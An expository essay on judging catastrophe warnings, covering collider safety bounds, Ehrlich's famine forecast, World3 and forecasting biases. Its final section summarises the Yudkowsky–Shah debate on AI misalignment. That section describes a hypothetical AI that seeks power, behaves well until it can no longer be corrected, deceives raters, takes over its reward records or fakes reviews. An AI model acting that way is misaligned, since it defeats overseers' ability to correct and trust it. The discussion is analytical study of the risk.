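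Kent objected that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people means an expected 120 deaths, and that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. That level of risk would also be consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point if the collider ran for 500 million years. Brookhaven's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found no reason to delay the collider. In the first version, the reviewers wrote that one set of assumptions left "a comfortable margin of error", but Kent found that those assumptions allowed a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The reviewers dropped the phrase after he criticised it, and stressed that they relied mainly on the theoretical arguments.

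These figures are upper bounds, the highest risks that the evidence fails to exclude, and Kent accepts that the true risk may be zero. But he argues that anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. Some of the bounds were also weaker than they looked. The review based its bounds on the Moon's survival, and set them at the level where cosmic rays would have been expected to make one dangerous strangelet there in the Moon's lifetime. The Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving at that level, so its survival favors zero risk over a risk that high by only 2.7 to 1.

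For comparison, Kent took a British rule for nuclear waste that capped the risk of killing a handful of people at one in a million a year. Scaled up to the world's population, the same standard requires a risk well below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Kent partly accepts the objection that this ignores the benefits of research, but says that benefits can only justify a risk, not make it negligible.

### White dwarfs and neutron stars

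Giddings and Mangano (2008) closed the gap for black holes with a series of arguments in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. In each argument after the first, they assume the previous one has failed.

Any black holes made in a collider are expected to evaporate. Several derivations support Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes radiate, and a black hole made from quarks should also be able to decay back into ordinary particles. If that is wrong and black holes are stable, most would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would lose energy to the surrounding matter and stop inside the Earth or, if they were heavier, the Sun. Both bodies still exist, so stable charged black holes must be harmless.

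That leaves black holes that are stable but quickly lose their charge. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allows such black holes, but calculated what would happen anyway. The black holes would grow faster if the extra dimensions strengthened gravity over a longer range. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in dense stars.

| Range of stronger gravity | Inside the Earth | Inside white dwarfs |
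|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 nanometres | Growth would take longer than the Sun will last | No firm limit |
| 1.5 to 20 nanometres | Growth would take longer than the Sun will last | Black holes would already have destroyed old stars |
| Over 20 nanometres | Growth might be fast enough to matter | Black holes would already have destroyed old stars |

A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth, so it can stop even a fast, neutral black hole. In a theory with seven dimensions of space and time, for example, black holes would consume such a star within about 80 million years, yet astronomers know of massive white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The safe ranges in the two columns overlap, so whatever the range of gravity, a black hole that could destroy the Earth soon would also destroy the white dwarfs.

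Neutron stars are denser still and provide a partly separate check. Their magnetic fields deflect many cosmic rays, but some neutron stars have a companion star. A cosmic ray that hits the companion could make a neutral black hole, which would fly on into the neutron star because magnetic fields wouldn't deflect it. Giddings and Mangano also considered black holes made by neutrinos, which magnetic fields don't deflect either, but they did not treat the resulting bound as certain because nobody had measured the necessary neutrino flux.

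The result applies to the LHC's energies. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) had to recalculate the production, capture and growth of black holes for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy.

### The survivors' view

A second weakness of the argument from the Earth's survival is that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, as Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*. If cosmic rays destroyed most planets within a million years, observers on the surviving planets would still look back on a long, safe history.

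The remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would have left us alive to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom mention the other planets and very old stars. The white dwarfs also work, since life on Earth doesn't depend on them.

This doesn't work for a third collider scenario, in which a collision makes empty space collapse into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They reasoned that if such collapses were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less than once in a billion years. They assumed that collider accidents are at least 1,000 times rarer than natural ones, and so put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion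 a year.

Kent replies in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the date Earth formed is usually no evidence of how likely a disaster is. If a disaster can strike only after a planet exists, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early. The inference works only for disasters that would also ruin the region before the planet forms, such as collapsing space, but not for strangelets or asteroids. Kent adds that the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10 under the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions.

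### When the safety argument may be wrong

Mangano once said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC was below 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is that reliable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what follows. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is

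$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in 1,000. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The total is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the report's figure to one in a trillion would lower the total by only about 0.1%, so having someone check the argument would do more good.

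The formula is a linear pool that weights the model by the chance that the argument is sound. A logarithmic pool with the same weights would give 1.01 in a billion and almost erase the doubt. That would be a mistake here because the argument is either sound or unsound.

How often are scientific arguments flawed? Ord and colleagues collected some rough evidence:

- Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. One analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
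- Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them.
- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

Most of the errors in the third group came from rounding or copying, and would not turn a safe experiment into a dangerous one. Omissions from a model are more worrying. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, even though they understood the relevant theory and knew the stakes. Long arguments are also more prone to error. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps for their strangelet bound, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about 0.3%, which is far larger than the bound itself.

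### Several arguments are better than one

Ord and colleagues recommend using independent arguments for the same conclusion. Extra arguments, like a reactor's backup pumps, add much less protection if a single flaw could defeat them all. Kent warned of this problem in the safety case for RHIC, where the bounds from astronomy relied on some of the same theory as the arguments they were meant to back up.

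The black-hole arguments are connected in a more helpful way, because the failure of the first would strengthen the second. A black hole would lose its charge through quantum effects much like those that should make it evaporate. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too. The black holes would then stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and Sun would count as evidence again.

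Ord and colleagues also suggest having other people repeat the calculations, having a "red team" try to prove the danger while a "blue team" assesses it, and testing a method on smaller, more frequent accidents.

### The number nobody knows

The weakest part of the formula is $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the risk if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. With the other numbers from the example fixed, the answer varies widely depending on the value we choose for it.

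| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

"Probing the Improbable" applies its formula to the LHC with an acceptable limit of 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. The paper argues that nobody had justified such a low figure, so the safety report should not settle the question. A defender of the LHC could answer that nobody had justified a higher figure either.

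If the safety argument fails, we are left with whatever probability of disaster we would have assigned without it. The steps of the failure model can narrow the range of that probability. A strangelet disaster requires strange matter to be stable, negatively charged lumps of it to be stable too, and the collider to make one. If each step has a 1% chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is at most one in a million, even with no safety argument. Those percentages are guesses, but people can argue about them one at a time.

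An error in LA-602 would be dangerous only if air burned more easily than calculated, and by enough to overcome the safety factor at temperatures that a real bomb could reach. Most possible errors would not change the report's conclusion about safety.

Without such constraints, the formula is easy to abuse. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, criticises people who give a dramatic claim about the distant future a 1% probability without new evidence, then treat it as decisive because the stakes are huge. He argues that anyone can make up such claims. One of his examples is a future in which a dictator called Carol tortures everyone, which he says deserves a tiny probability until somebody offers evidence for it. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, answers that people reasonably disagree about what is implausible, and that Thorstad can't treat his own low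 starting probabilities as the default. In the collider debate, then, a critic has to show why a flaw in the safety argument would leave a real danger, and a defender who puts that danger at one in a billion has to justify that figure.

### When the failure model may be wrong

The same formula works for a warning, with $A$ now meaning that the failure model is sound. For the footbridge, a one in 1,000 chance that the corrosion model is flawed lowers the estimated risk of collapse only from 60% to 59.9%, and even a 50% chance leaves it at 31%. A warning can therefore still be serious when its model is quite likely to be flawed, whereas even a small chance of a flaw matters a great deal to an argument that something is almost impossible.

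General scepticism is a weak answer to a warning of catastrophe. Suppose a physicist in 1945 thinks that such frightening theories are wrong nine times out of ten, and so gives the burning of the atmosphere a 10% chance. That risk is far too high to justify testing a bomb. The physicist then sees a calculation showing that air loses heat faster than the reactions can supply it, and puts the chance of a fatal flaw in the calculation at only one in 1,000. If the risk would return to 10% given such a flaw, the total risk is now about one in 10,000. The calculation has cut the estimated risk a thousandfold because it rules out a step that the fire needs. One in 10,000 is still far too high, so the physicist would want a second, independent argument, or evidence that the risk would be below 10% even if the calculation were flawed.

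Some people object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that any act is perfectly safe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this problem, usually called "Pascal's mugging", in which someone wins an argument just by claiming that the stakes are enormous. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that this would destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel. The bomb's designers had a mechanism that made disaster more likely if they detonated the bomb than if they didn't, which gave them a reason to worry and something definite to calculate.

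## Famine and resource exhaustion: detailed warnings that failed

Physicists could dismiss the warning that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because air loses heat faster than nuclear reactions can supply it. The famine warnings of the 1960s did not depend on anything physically impossible. The populations of many poor countries were doubling every 20 to 35 years, and many people there did not have enough to eat. But the predicted famines did not come, mainly because farmers, governments and parents changed what they did.

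### Ehrlich's forecast

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist known to colleagues for his work on butterflies, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs". The book sold millions of copies and made him a celebrity, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*.

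Ehrlich's causal account began with public health campaigns, which had cut death rates very quickly. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the rate fell from 22 per thousand people in 1945 to 10 in 1954, largely because DDT killed the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Birth rates stayed high. With 30 births and 10 deaths per thousand, a population grows by 2% a year and doubles in 35 years. About 40% of people in poor countries were under 15, so the number of births was going to increase. Food production in these countries had kept up with population until about 1958 and then fallen behind. After bad harvests, the world had 2% less food per person in 1966. Only ten countries grew more than they ate, and the United States, which produced over half of the surplus, had used up its reserves. Ehrlich concluded that either birth rates would fall or death rates would rise, and that it was too late to prevent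 a rise in death rates.

He thought the pessimists were probably right, and that if they were, massive famines might come in the early 1970s and would certainly come by the early 1980s. He quoted one expert who could not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. Another gave two-to-one odds that India's grain harvest would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years.

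India's grain harvest rose from about 94 million tonnes in 1968–69 to about 100 million and then 108 million in the next two years. By 1980–81 it was about 130 million tonnes and had roughly kept pace with the population. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia in the 1970s, often caused by war or government policy, killed perhaps a few million people. Ehrlich's predicted death toll was roughly fifty times too high. The world's death rate kept falling, though he had thought nothing could stop it from rising. According to United Nations figures cited in Wikipedia's entry on *The Population Bomb*, the undernourished share of humanity fell from 33% to about 16% between the book's publication and 2010.

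Ehrlich also wrote three scenarios, which he called possibilities, not predictions. In one, Chinese nuclear weapons kill more than 100 million Americans. Famine sweeps Asia even in the one he offered as cheerful. The scenarios differed in their politics, but all three assumed mass famine, the claim that most needed testing. The Ehrlichs later admitted that the scenarios were "way off", especially in their timing, and that they had underestimated the resilience of the world system.

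Ehrlich's warning is hard to defend as one that prevented the disaster, though some false alarms can be defended that way. He had said that no crash programme could prevent these deaths. Plant breeders, many of whom were also worried about famine, had already developed the new wheat, and Indian farmers were planting it before his book appeared.

In the last chapter, Ehrlich considers what would happen if he were wrong and offers a version of Pascal's wager. If he was right, action would save the world, and if he was wrong, people would still be better fed, better housed and happier. This leaves out the harm that the action itself could do. He wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, recalls that he wanted the United States to press India to sterilise men who had had several children, and to send helicopters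 and surgical instruments to help. Watertight doors at Fukushima would have wasted a modest sum if no tsunami had come, but compulsory sterilisation based on a mistaken forecast does terrible harm.

### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) made a more careful argument. The team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built World3, a computer model linking population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, growing industry uses up the richest deposits. Mining what is left takes more and more machinery, which leaves less investment for farms, health services and new factories. Food production and industry then decline, followed by population.

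*The Limits to Growth* (1972) concluded that if the trends of the time continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072, and that the most probable result was a sudden, uncontrollable decline. It also concluded that people could avoid the decline by changing course. The team ran a dozen scenarios and, according to Wikipedia's article on the book, called the results predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word".

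*The Limits to Growth* did not predict that resources would run out by 1990 or that the world would collapse by 2000, though critics have often mocked it for predicting both. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) and *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington) both point this out. The failure of Ehrlich's forecast, which did set a date, therefore doesn't refute World3, the book's model.

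The book's assumptions about resources did turn out too gloomy, and its treatment of chromium shows how. In 1972, the world had 775 million tonnes in known reserves and mined 1.85 million a year, enough for 419 years at a constant rate. But use was growing. If reserves are $R$, current yearly use is $P$ and use grows at a rate $r$, the metal lasts for

$$T = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(1+\frac{rR}{P}\right)$$

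Chromium reserves that would last 419 years at current use would last only 95 if use grew by 2.6% a year, the book's growth rate. Even five times the reserves would last only 154 years at that rate. The arithmetic is right, and it shows why dividing reserves by current use can mislead. But the formula also assumes that people will use more chromium every year until none is left, whatever the price.

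### What the models left out

Ehrlich knew about the new varieties of wheat and rice, but thought it too early to judge their potential. The new wheat was short and sturdy, so farmers could fertilise it heavily without the stalks falling over. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 24 million in 1971. Worldwide, a hectare of cereals now yields roughly three times as much as in the early 1960s.

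He also dismissed early falls in birth rates, comparing people who welcomed them to someone who takes a slightly milder day in December for a sign of spring. Yet the population growth rate peaked at about the time he was writing. Women had about five children each on average in the late 1960s and have a little over two today. The world's population still more than doubled, to over eight billion, so Ehrlich correctly predicted billions more people but was wrong that the world could not feed them. An earlier forecast did worse because it assumed the growth rate would keep rising. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes that forecast, a curve fitted to past growth that reached infinity on a date that passed last month.

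World3's main omission for metals was price. The economists Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen objected that the model had no mechanism for scarcity to raise prices. When copper becomes expensive, mining companies look for more of it and reopen poorer mines, power companies use aluminium cables, and scrap dealers recycle old pipes. Herrington replies that prices don't yet include the full cost of pollution, and cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, including untaxed damage, exceed 6% of the world's economic output.

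Both points seem right, because they concern different resources. The owner of a copper mine profits from scarcity and has a reason to save ore for later. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so nobody charges more for using it as it fills with carbon dioxide. The same problem ruined the cod fishery off Newfoundland, which Canada had to close in 1992. Each boat that held back left more fish for the others. Someone with a general faith that people will adapt would have done well at predicting metal prices but would probably not have expected the fishery to collapse.

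Meadows and colleagues' best answer to the optimists is that a response can come too late. They illustrate this with a riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. Someone who waits until it covers half the pond has one day left to cut it back. So how fast people respond matters as much as whether they respond. India's farmers doubled the wheat harvest in six years, while the country's population was doubling in about 30. By contrast, nobody could have repaired Challenger's seal during the shuttle's 73-second flight.

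A forecaster can include people's response to scarcity as one more step in the failure model. Suppose there is a 90% chance that population will outgrow existing farming methods and, if it does, a 10% chance that better methods will come too late. The chance of mass famine is then 9%, but a forecaster who leaves out the second step will report 90%.

### The bet on metal prices

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, and in 1980 he bet Ehrlich that metal prices would fall. Ehrlich's side chose the metals, which the encyclopedia entry *Scientific wager* lists as copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, with a notional $200 invested in each. If their total price after inflation was higher in ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would. A price can't fall below zero, so Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, while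 Simon's possible loss had no limit. *Better lucky than good*, a later paper, compares Simon's position to selling shares short.

Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, reported in a column that by 1990 all five prices had fallen and Ehrlich owed $576.07. Ehrlich told people the bet meant nothing. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor. But a falling man hits the street within seconds, and Ehrlich now gave no date by which prices would have to rise.

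Ehrlich was also unlucky to lose his bet with Simon. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill*, reran the bet with other starting years. In the published version (2010), Simon would have won in only 38.4% of the years since 1900, and the decade from 1980 was among the 15 worst for the metals' prices. These ten-year periods overlap, so the record contains only about ten separate decades.

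Over the whole period, the result looks better for Simon. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet* summarises an analysis by the data scientist Hannah Ritchie, who found that the five metals cost about as much in 2022 as in 1900, although the winner changed from decade to decade. The world now mines around forty times as much copper a year as it did in 1900. If growing use were exhausting the metals, their prices should have risen over that time. Simon's general view was right about metals, though his victory in 1990 was weak evidence for it.

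Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on measures such as the amount of fertile cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* discusses a study that scored the offer. Ehrlich and Schneider would mostly have won over the proposed ten years, but the results shift towards Simon over a longer period. Cropland per person falls whenever population grows faster than farmland, which was almost certain to happen. It doesn't measure whether people have enough to eat, because each field may yield more.

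### Testing World3 against the data

Turner compared World3's original scenarios with data for 1970–2000, and later with newer data. The business-as-usual scenario, which ends in collapse, matched the data most closely. Herrington repeated the comparison with a revised version of the model, using ten variables and data up to about 2019.

| Scenario | What happens in it | Times closest to the data | Food per person, compared with the data |
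|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Resources run short and society collapses | 4 | 15% too low |
| Business as usual with double the resources | Pollution causes the collapse | 6 | 14% too low |
| Exceptional technological progress | The cost of technology brings a milder decline | 7 | 12% too low |
| Technology plus a deliberate end to growth | Population and welfare level off | 3 | 10% too low |

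When scenarios tied for the closest fit, Herrington counted the tie for each of them. No scenario fitted the data on two of the variables. Growth stops within about a decade in the two scenarios with the most close fits, so Herrington took the results as a warning. But Herrington also says that the scenarios hardly differ before 2020. Data from before they diverge can't show whether the world is heading for a collapse or a soft landing, just as 24 safe shuttle flights could not distinguish a low risk from a moderate one.

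All four scenarios matched the amount of food to within 20%, which Herrington counted as agreement, but they got the direction of change wrong. Over the last five years of data, food per person fell in all four scenarios while it was actually rising. The error in the rate of change was between −193% and −342%, and any error below −100% means that the model moved in the opposite direction from the world. Some of Ehrlich's pessimism about farming therefore seems to be built into World3, even in its more hopeful versions.

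Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the World3 model to fit the data better. The adjusted model still collapses, but most variables peak higher and a few years later. According to *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, a commentary on the work, the team varied 35 parameters to match eight data series. With that many parameters to adjust, a good fit to eight fairly smooth curves is not surprising. The team also did not change how the model links its parts, and those links produce the collapse. A stronger test would compare World3 with a rival model that has a proper price mechanism, using data that neither had used before.

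Defenders of World3 also have a reasonable point. Critics showed that small changes to some parameters can greatly alter the model's path, but when Turner reran it with those changes, it still produced overshoot and collapse. In the business-as-usual scenario, steep decline starts around 2030, so the next ten years should test the model much better than the past fifty have.

### Why details persuade

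Adding a step to a chain like the footbridge engineer's makes the chain less likely, but it may make the story more convincing by supplying a motive or a cause.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging a detailed claim more likely than a broader claim that includes it is known as the *conjunction fallacy*.

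They found it among professionals as well. In 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, at 0.14% on average. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States that year. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

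People are less likely to rate a combination of two things as more common than one of them alone when the question asks for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, and 65% of people gave a higher figure for the second. When the questions asked how many out of 100 men, only 25% made this mistake.

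These experiments show that the two answers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. In another question, people gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. The earthquake story may have been too persuasive, or the people asked only about floods may have forgotten that earthquakes can cause them and so given too low an estimate. A detailed warning can mislead people about one path to disaster and still remind them of a path they had missed. As in a reactor, a disaster needs only one path, so the improbability of Ehrlich's nuclear war in Thailand was not evidence against famine by other paths.

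### Experts with one big idea

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist Karnofsky cited on foxes and hedgehogs, tested whether experts with a favourite theory make better forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question asked the expert to give a probability to each of three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. Tetlock then waited to see what happened. He also used a questionnaire to sort the experts into hedgehogs, who have one big idea, and foxes.

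On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal chances, and worse than simple statistical rules. The hedgehogs did worse than the foxes, mainly because they were too confident. They did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, and Ehrlich was attempting much like that kind of forecast.

This is a reason to be wary of forecasters who explain everything by population growth. It is a much weaker reason to doubt an engineer who says that one rubber ring will stiffen in the cold, because Tetlock measured styles of thinking, not whether a forecast rested on a causal mechanism. Tetlock also found that when experts imagined various futures in detail, they raised the probability of each one until the total was well above 100%, and that foxes did this more than hedgehogs.

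### Which warnings people remember

Challenger and Fukushima are famous because the disasters happened. Investigators then searched the files and found the people who had warned of them. After a safe launch, nobody searches the files for an engineer who objected.

This can badly distort an estimate of how often warnings are right. Suppose engineers give 1,000 detailed warnings and 20 come true. Historians record 18 of those 20, but only 20 of the 980 false alarms. Someone who reads the histories will find that 47% of the 38 recorded warnings came true, when the real figure is 2%. Most false alarms are forgotten within months, but a few stay famous, including Ehrlich's. Demsas was objecting to a tribute in a leading scientific journal that called Ehrlich a "visionary" after his death.

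Warnings can also look mistaken because people acted on them. Programmers spent years correcting software that could not handle the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided that the danger had been imaginary.

A fair sample would have to include every warning from a defined source, such as all the formal objections that engineers at one agency filed over twenty years. Researchers would need to record each warning's mechanism, date and, if possible, probability before the outcome was known. They would also need to note whether anyone acted on the warning, and count the disasters that nobody predicted.

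The existing counts fall well short of this, and they support opposite conclusions. In a 2011 paper, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, forecasting researchers who think fears of global warming are exaggerated, collected 26 past alarms they considered similar and judged that none of the forecasts had been correct. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues (2007) reviewed 88 cases that people had cited as false alarms leading to needless regulation, and could confirm only four. In many of the others, the risk was real or still in dispute, or regulators had never acted.

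Each team started from cases that someone had already chosen to make a point, and each had to decide what counted as a false alarm, so neither figure can serve as the success rate of detailed warnings in general. An organisation could do better with its own records. If its engineers had filed 40 comparable objections and two had proved right, 5% would be a reasonable initial estimate of the chance that the next one is right, before anyone examined the evidence for its specific mechanism.

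## The dispute over AI misalignment: concrete mechanisms or general reasons for hope

Nobody has built an AI system that could overpower humanity, so nobody can count how often warnings about such systems proved right, as an organisation can with its engineers' past objections. People who fear these systems argue mainly from a detailed model of how they could cause disaster. Many who disagree rely on more general considerations, though some propose mechanisms of their own. In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued at length over which kind of reasoning to trust. Yudkowsky thought catastrophe was nearly certain, while Shah thought it was possible but could not see what justified near-certainty.

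### How people could lose control

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Suppose a parcel company trains a system to run its whole business. The failure model has four steps:

1. Training selects for planning. Developers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the system in whatever direction improves its scores. On hard tasks, such as keeping parcels moving during a strike, a system scores well only if it can forecast consequences, spot obstacles and find ways around them.
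2. Training does not fix the goal behind the planning. If customers rate the service, a system that wants parcels to arrive and one that wants high ratings will behave alike for as long as good service is the easiest way to get high ratings.
3. Many goals are easier to reach with power. Money, computers and protection from being switched off would help both systems. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*.
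4. A misaligned system that understood its position would behave well while people could still correct it, and stop once they couldn't.

Several researchers, including Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, and Alexander Turner and colleagues, have tried to prove versions of the third step mathematically. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to these theorems. One gap is that developers do not pick goals at random, so even if most possible goals favour seeking power, the goals of a trained system may not. The danger depends on which goals training tends to produce, so most of the dispute is about the second step.

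### Reasons for hope, with and without mechanisms

In an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Shah said that gradual progress would let developers correct systems as they went along. Systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could kill everyone, and people would learn from the smaller failures. He expected others to object that companies would instead patch the visible problem and carry on, roughly as NASA did with its eroded O-rings. The fourth step of the failure model also directly challenges Shah's argument, because a system that waits for its chance produces no small failures to learn from. But deception takes skill, and if that skill grows gradually, some early systems should attempt it and get caught.

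A second reply is that training selects for good behaviour as well as ability. Pessimists often compare training to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. In 2023 the researcher Quintin Pope, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, argued that the comparison fails. Evolution could not select against a craving for ice cream before ice cream existed, and our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a desire. Developers can penalise bad behaviour when they see it, and their models have already learned a great deal about human values from text. This is a claim about how goals form, so it directly contradicts the second step.

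Coordination is a third source of hope, since governments and companies might agree not to build the most dangerous systems. Richard Ngo, another researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, came away about 15% closer to Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the arguments about how hard coordination would be.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fourth argument in their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology". They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. A company would not trust a system with important decisions until it had proved reliable on less important ones, so it would soon drop a system that took instructions absurdly literally. This is a real mechanism that answers fears about clumsy systems well, but it is weaker against a system that passes the early tests on purpose. It also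 depends on companies being patient even when a rival is not.

### What Yudkowsky and Shah disagreed about

In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the two agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Both thought any plan powerful enough to change the world would require the kind of reasoning about consequences that makes a misaligned system dangerous. Shah said he too would be very pessimistic if superintelligence were coming soon, its goals were misaligned by default, and nobody had a realistic remedy, but he doubted the last two conditions.

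Yudkowsky's main complaint was that optimists stay abstract. Asked whether an AI that "just helps humans" is powerful, an optimist can picture it handing over complete instructions for building molecular machines. Asked whether it is safe, the optimist can picture it giving a mathematician a hint. Both pictures are valid, but they describe different systems.

Shah made the same complaint about stories of doom. He could easily imagine a hostile superintelligence designing a deadly pathogen, but the stories were vague about how anyone had built the superintelligence and why it was hostile. He also offered some concrete hopes, such as AI assistants that could label the parts of a neural network in words people understand, translate the network into readable code, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky replied that better tools like these would mostly give people stronger evidence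 that their AI systems were planning to kill them, without a way to stop those systems. Shah pointed out that developers could also train a system on the inputs that made it misbehave.

They then considered a training scheme in which people rate an AI system's replies to emails and social media posts, and the developers hope that its good conduct will carry over to much more dangerous work. Yudkowsky expected the system's skill to carry over but not its willingness to accept correction. In support, Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argued that training constantly reinforces useful ways of thinking because they help with every task, whereas human values are not part of the problems themselves. Shah replied that text from the internet contains a lot about human values, and that human ratings are not far removed from those values. He also noted that a robot that has learned to drive using only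 blue cars may drive red ones perfectly well. He regarded the scheme as neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe.

Shah said that an uncharitable observer might accuse Yudkowsky of a "Murphy bias", the assumption that anything not proven safe will go as badly as possible. Yudkowsky replied that surprises are rarely symmetrical when people work with powerful forces. When engineers misjudge a rocket, for example, it rarely performs better than they expected. He also cited experiments in which people's "expected" forecasts for their projects matched their best-case forecasts, while the actual results were usually worse than their worst-case forecasts.

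Yudkowsky's point about rockets is fair, but rocket engineers learn from explosions. He expects no such recovery with a superintelligence because he thinks the first serious failure would kill everyone. Shah suggested that this might be the real disagreement. He accepted that people would get no second chance with a system they couldn't control, but not that work on weaker systems would tell them almost nothing about it.

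Shah also repeatedly pointed to a gap in the argument. When he asked why an AI's goals would be bad, he often heard that a capable system with a bad goal would remove anyone in its way, which assumes the bad goal. Yudkowsky later gave two answers, the first of which was a comparison with evolution. The abilities humans evolved on the savannah also let them build Moon rockets, but their desires became less closely tied to leaving descendants.

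The second concerned the ratings people give an AI system's work. Raters make systematic mistakes, and a system that learned exactly what produces high ratings would exploit those mistakes. It would get even higher ratings by deceiving the raters or taking over the machine that records their answers. So in Yudkowsky's view, a system that learned its training objective perfectly would be just as deadly as one that learned it badly. In the parcel company, the system might find that faking reviews is cheaper than delivering parcels.

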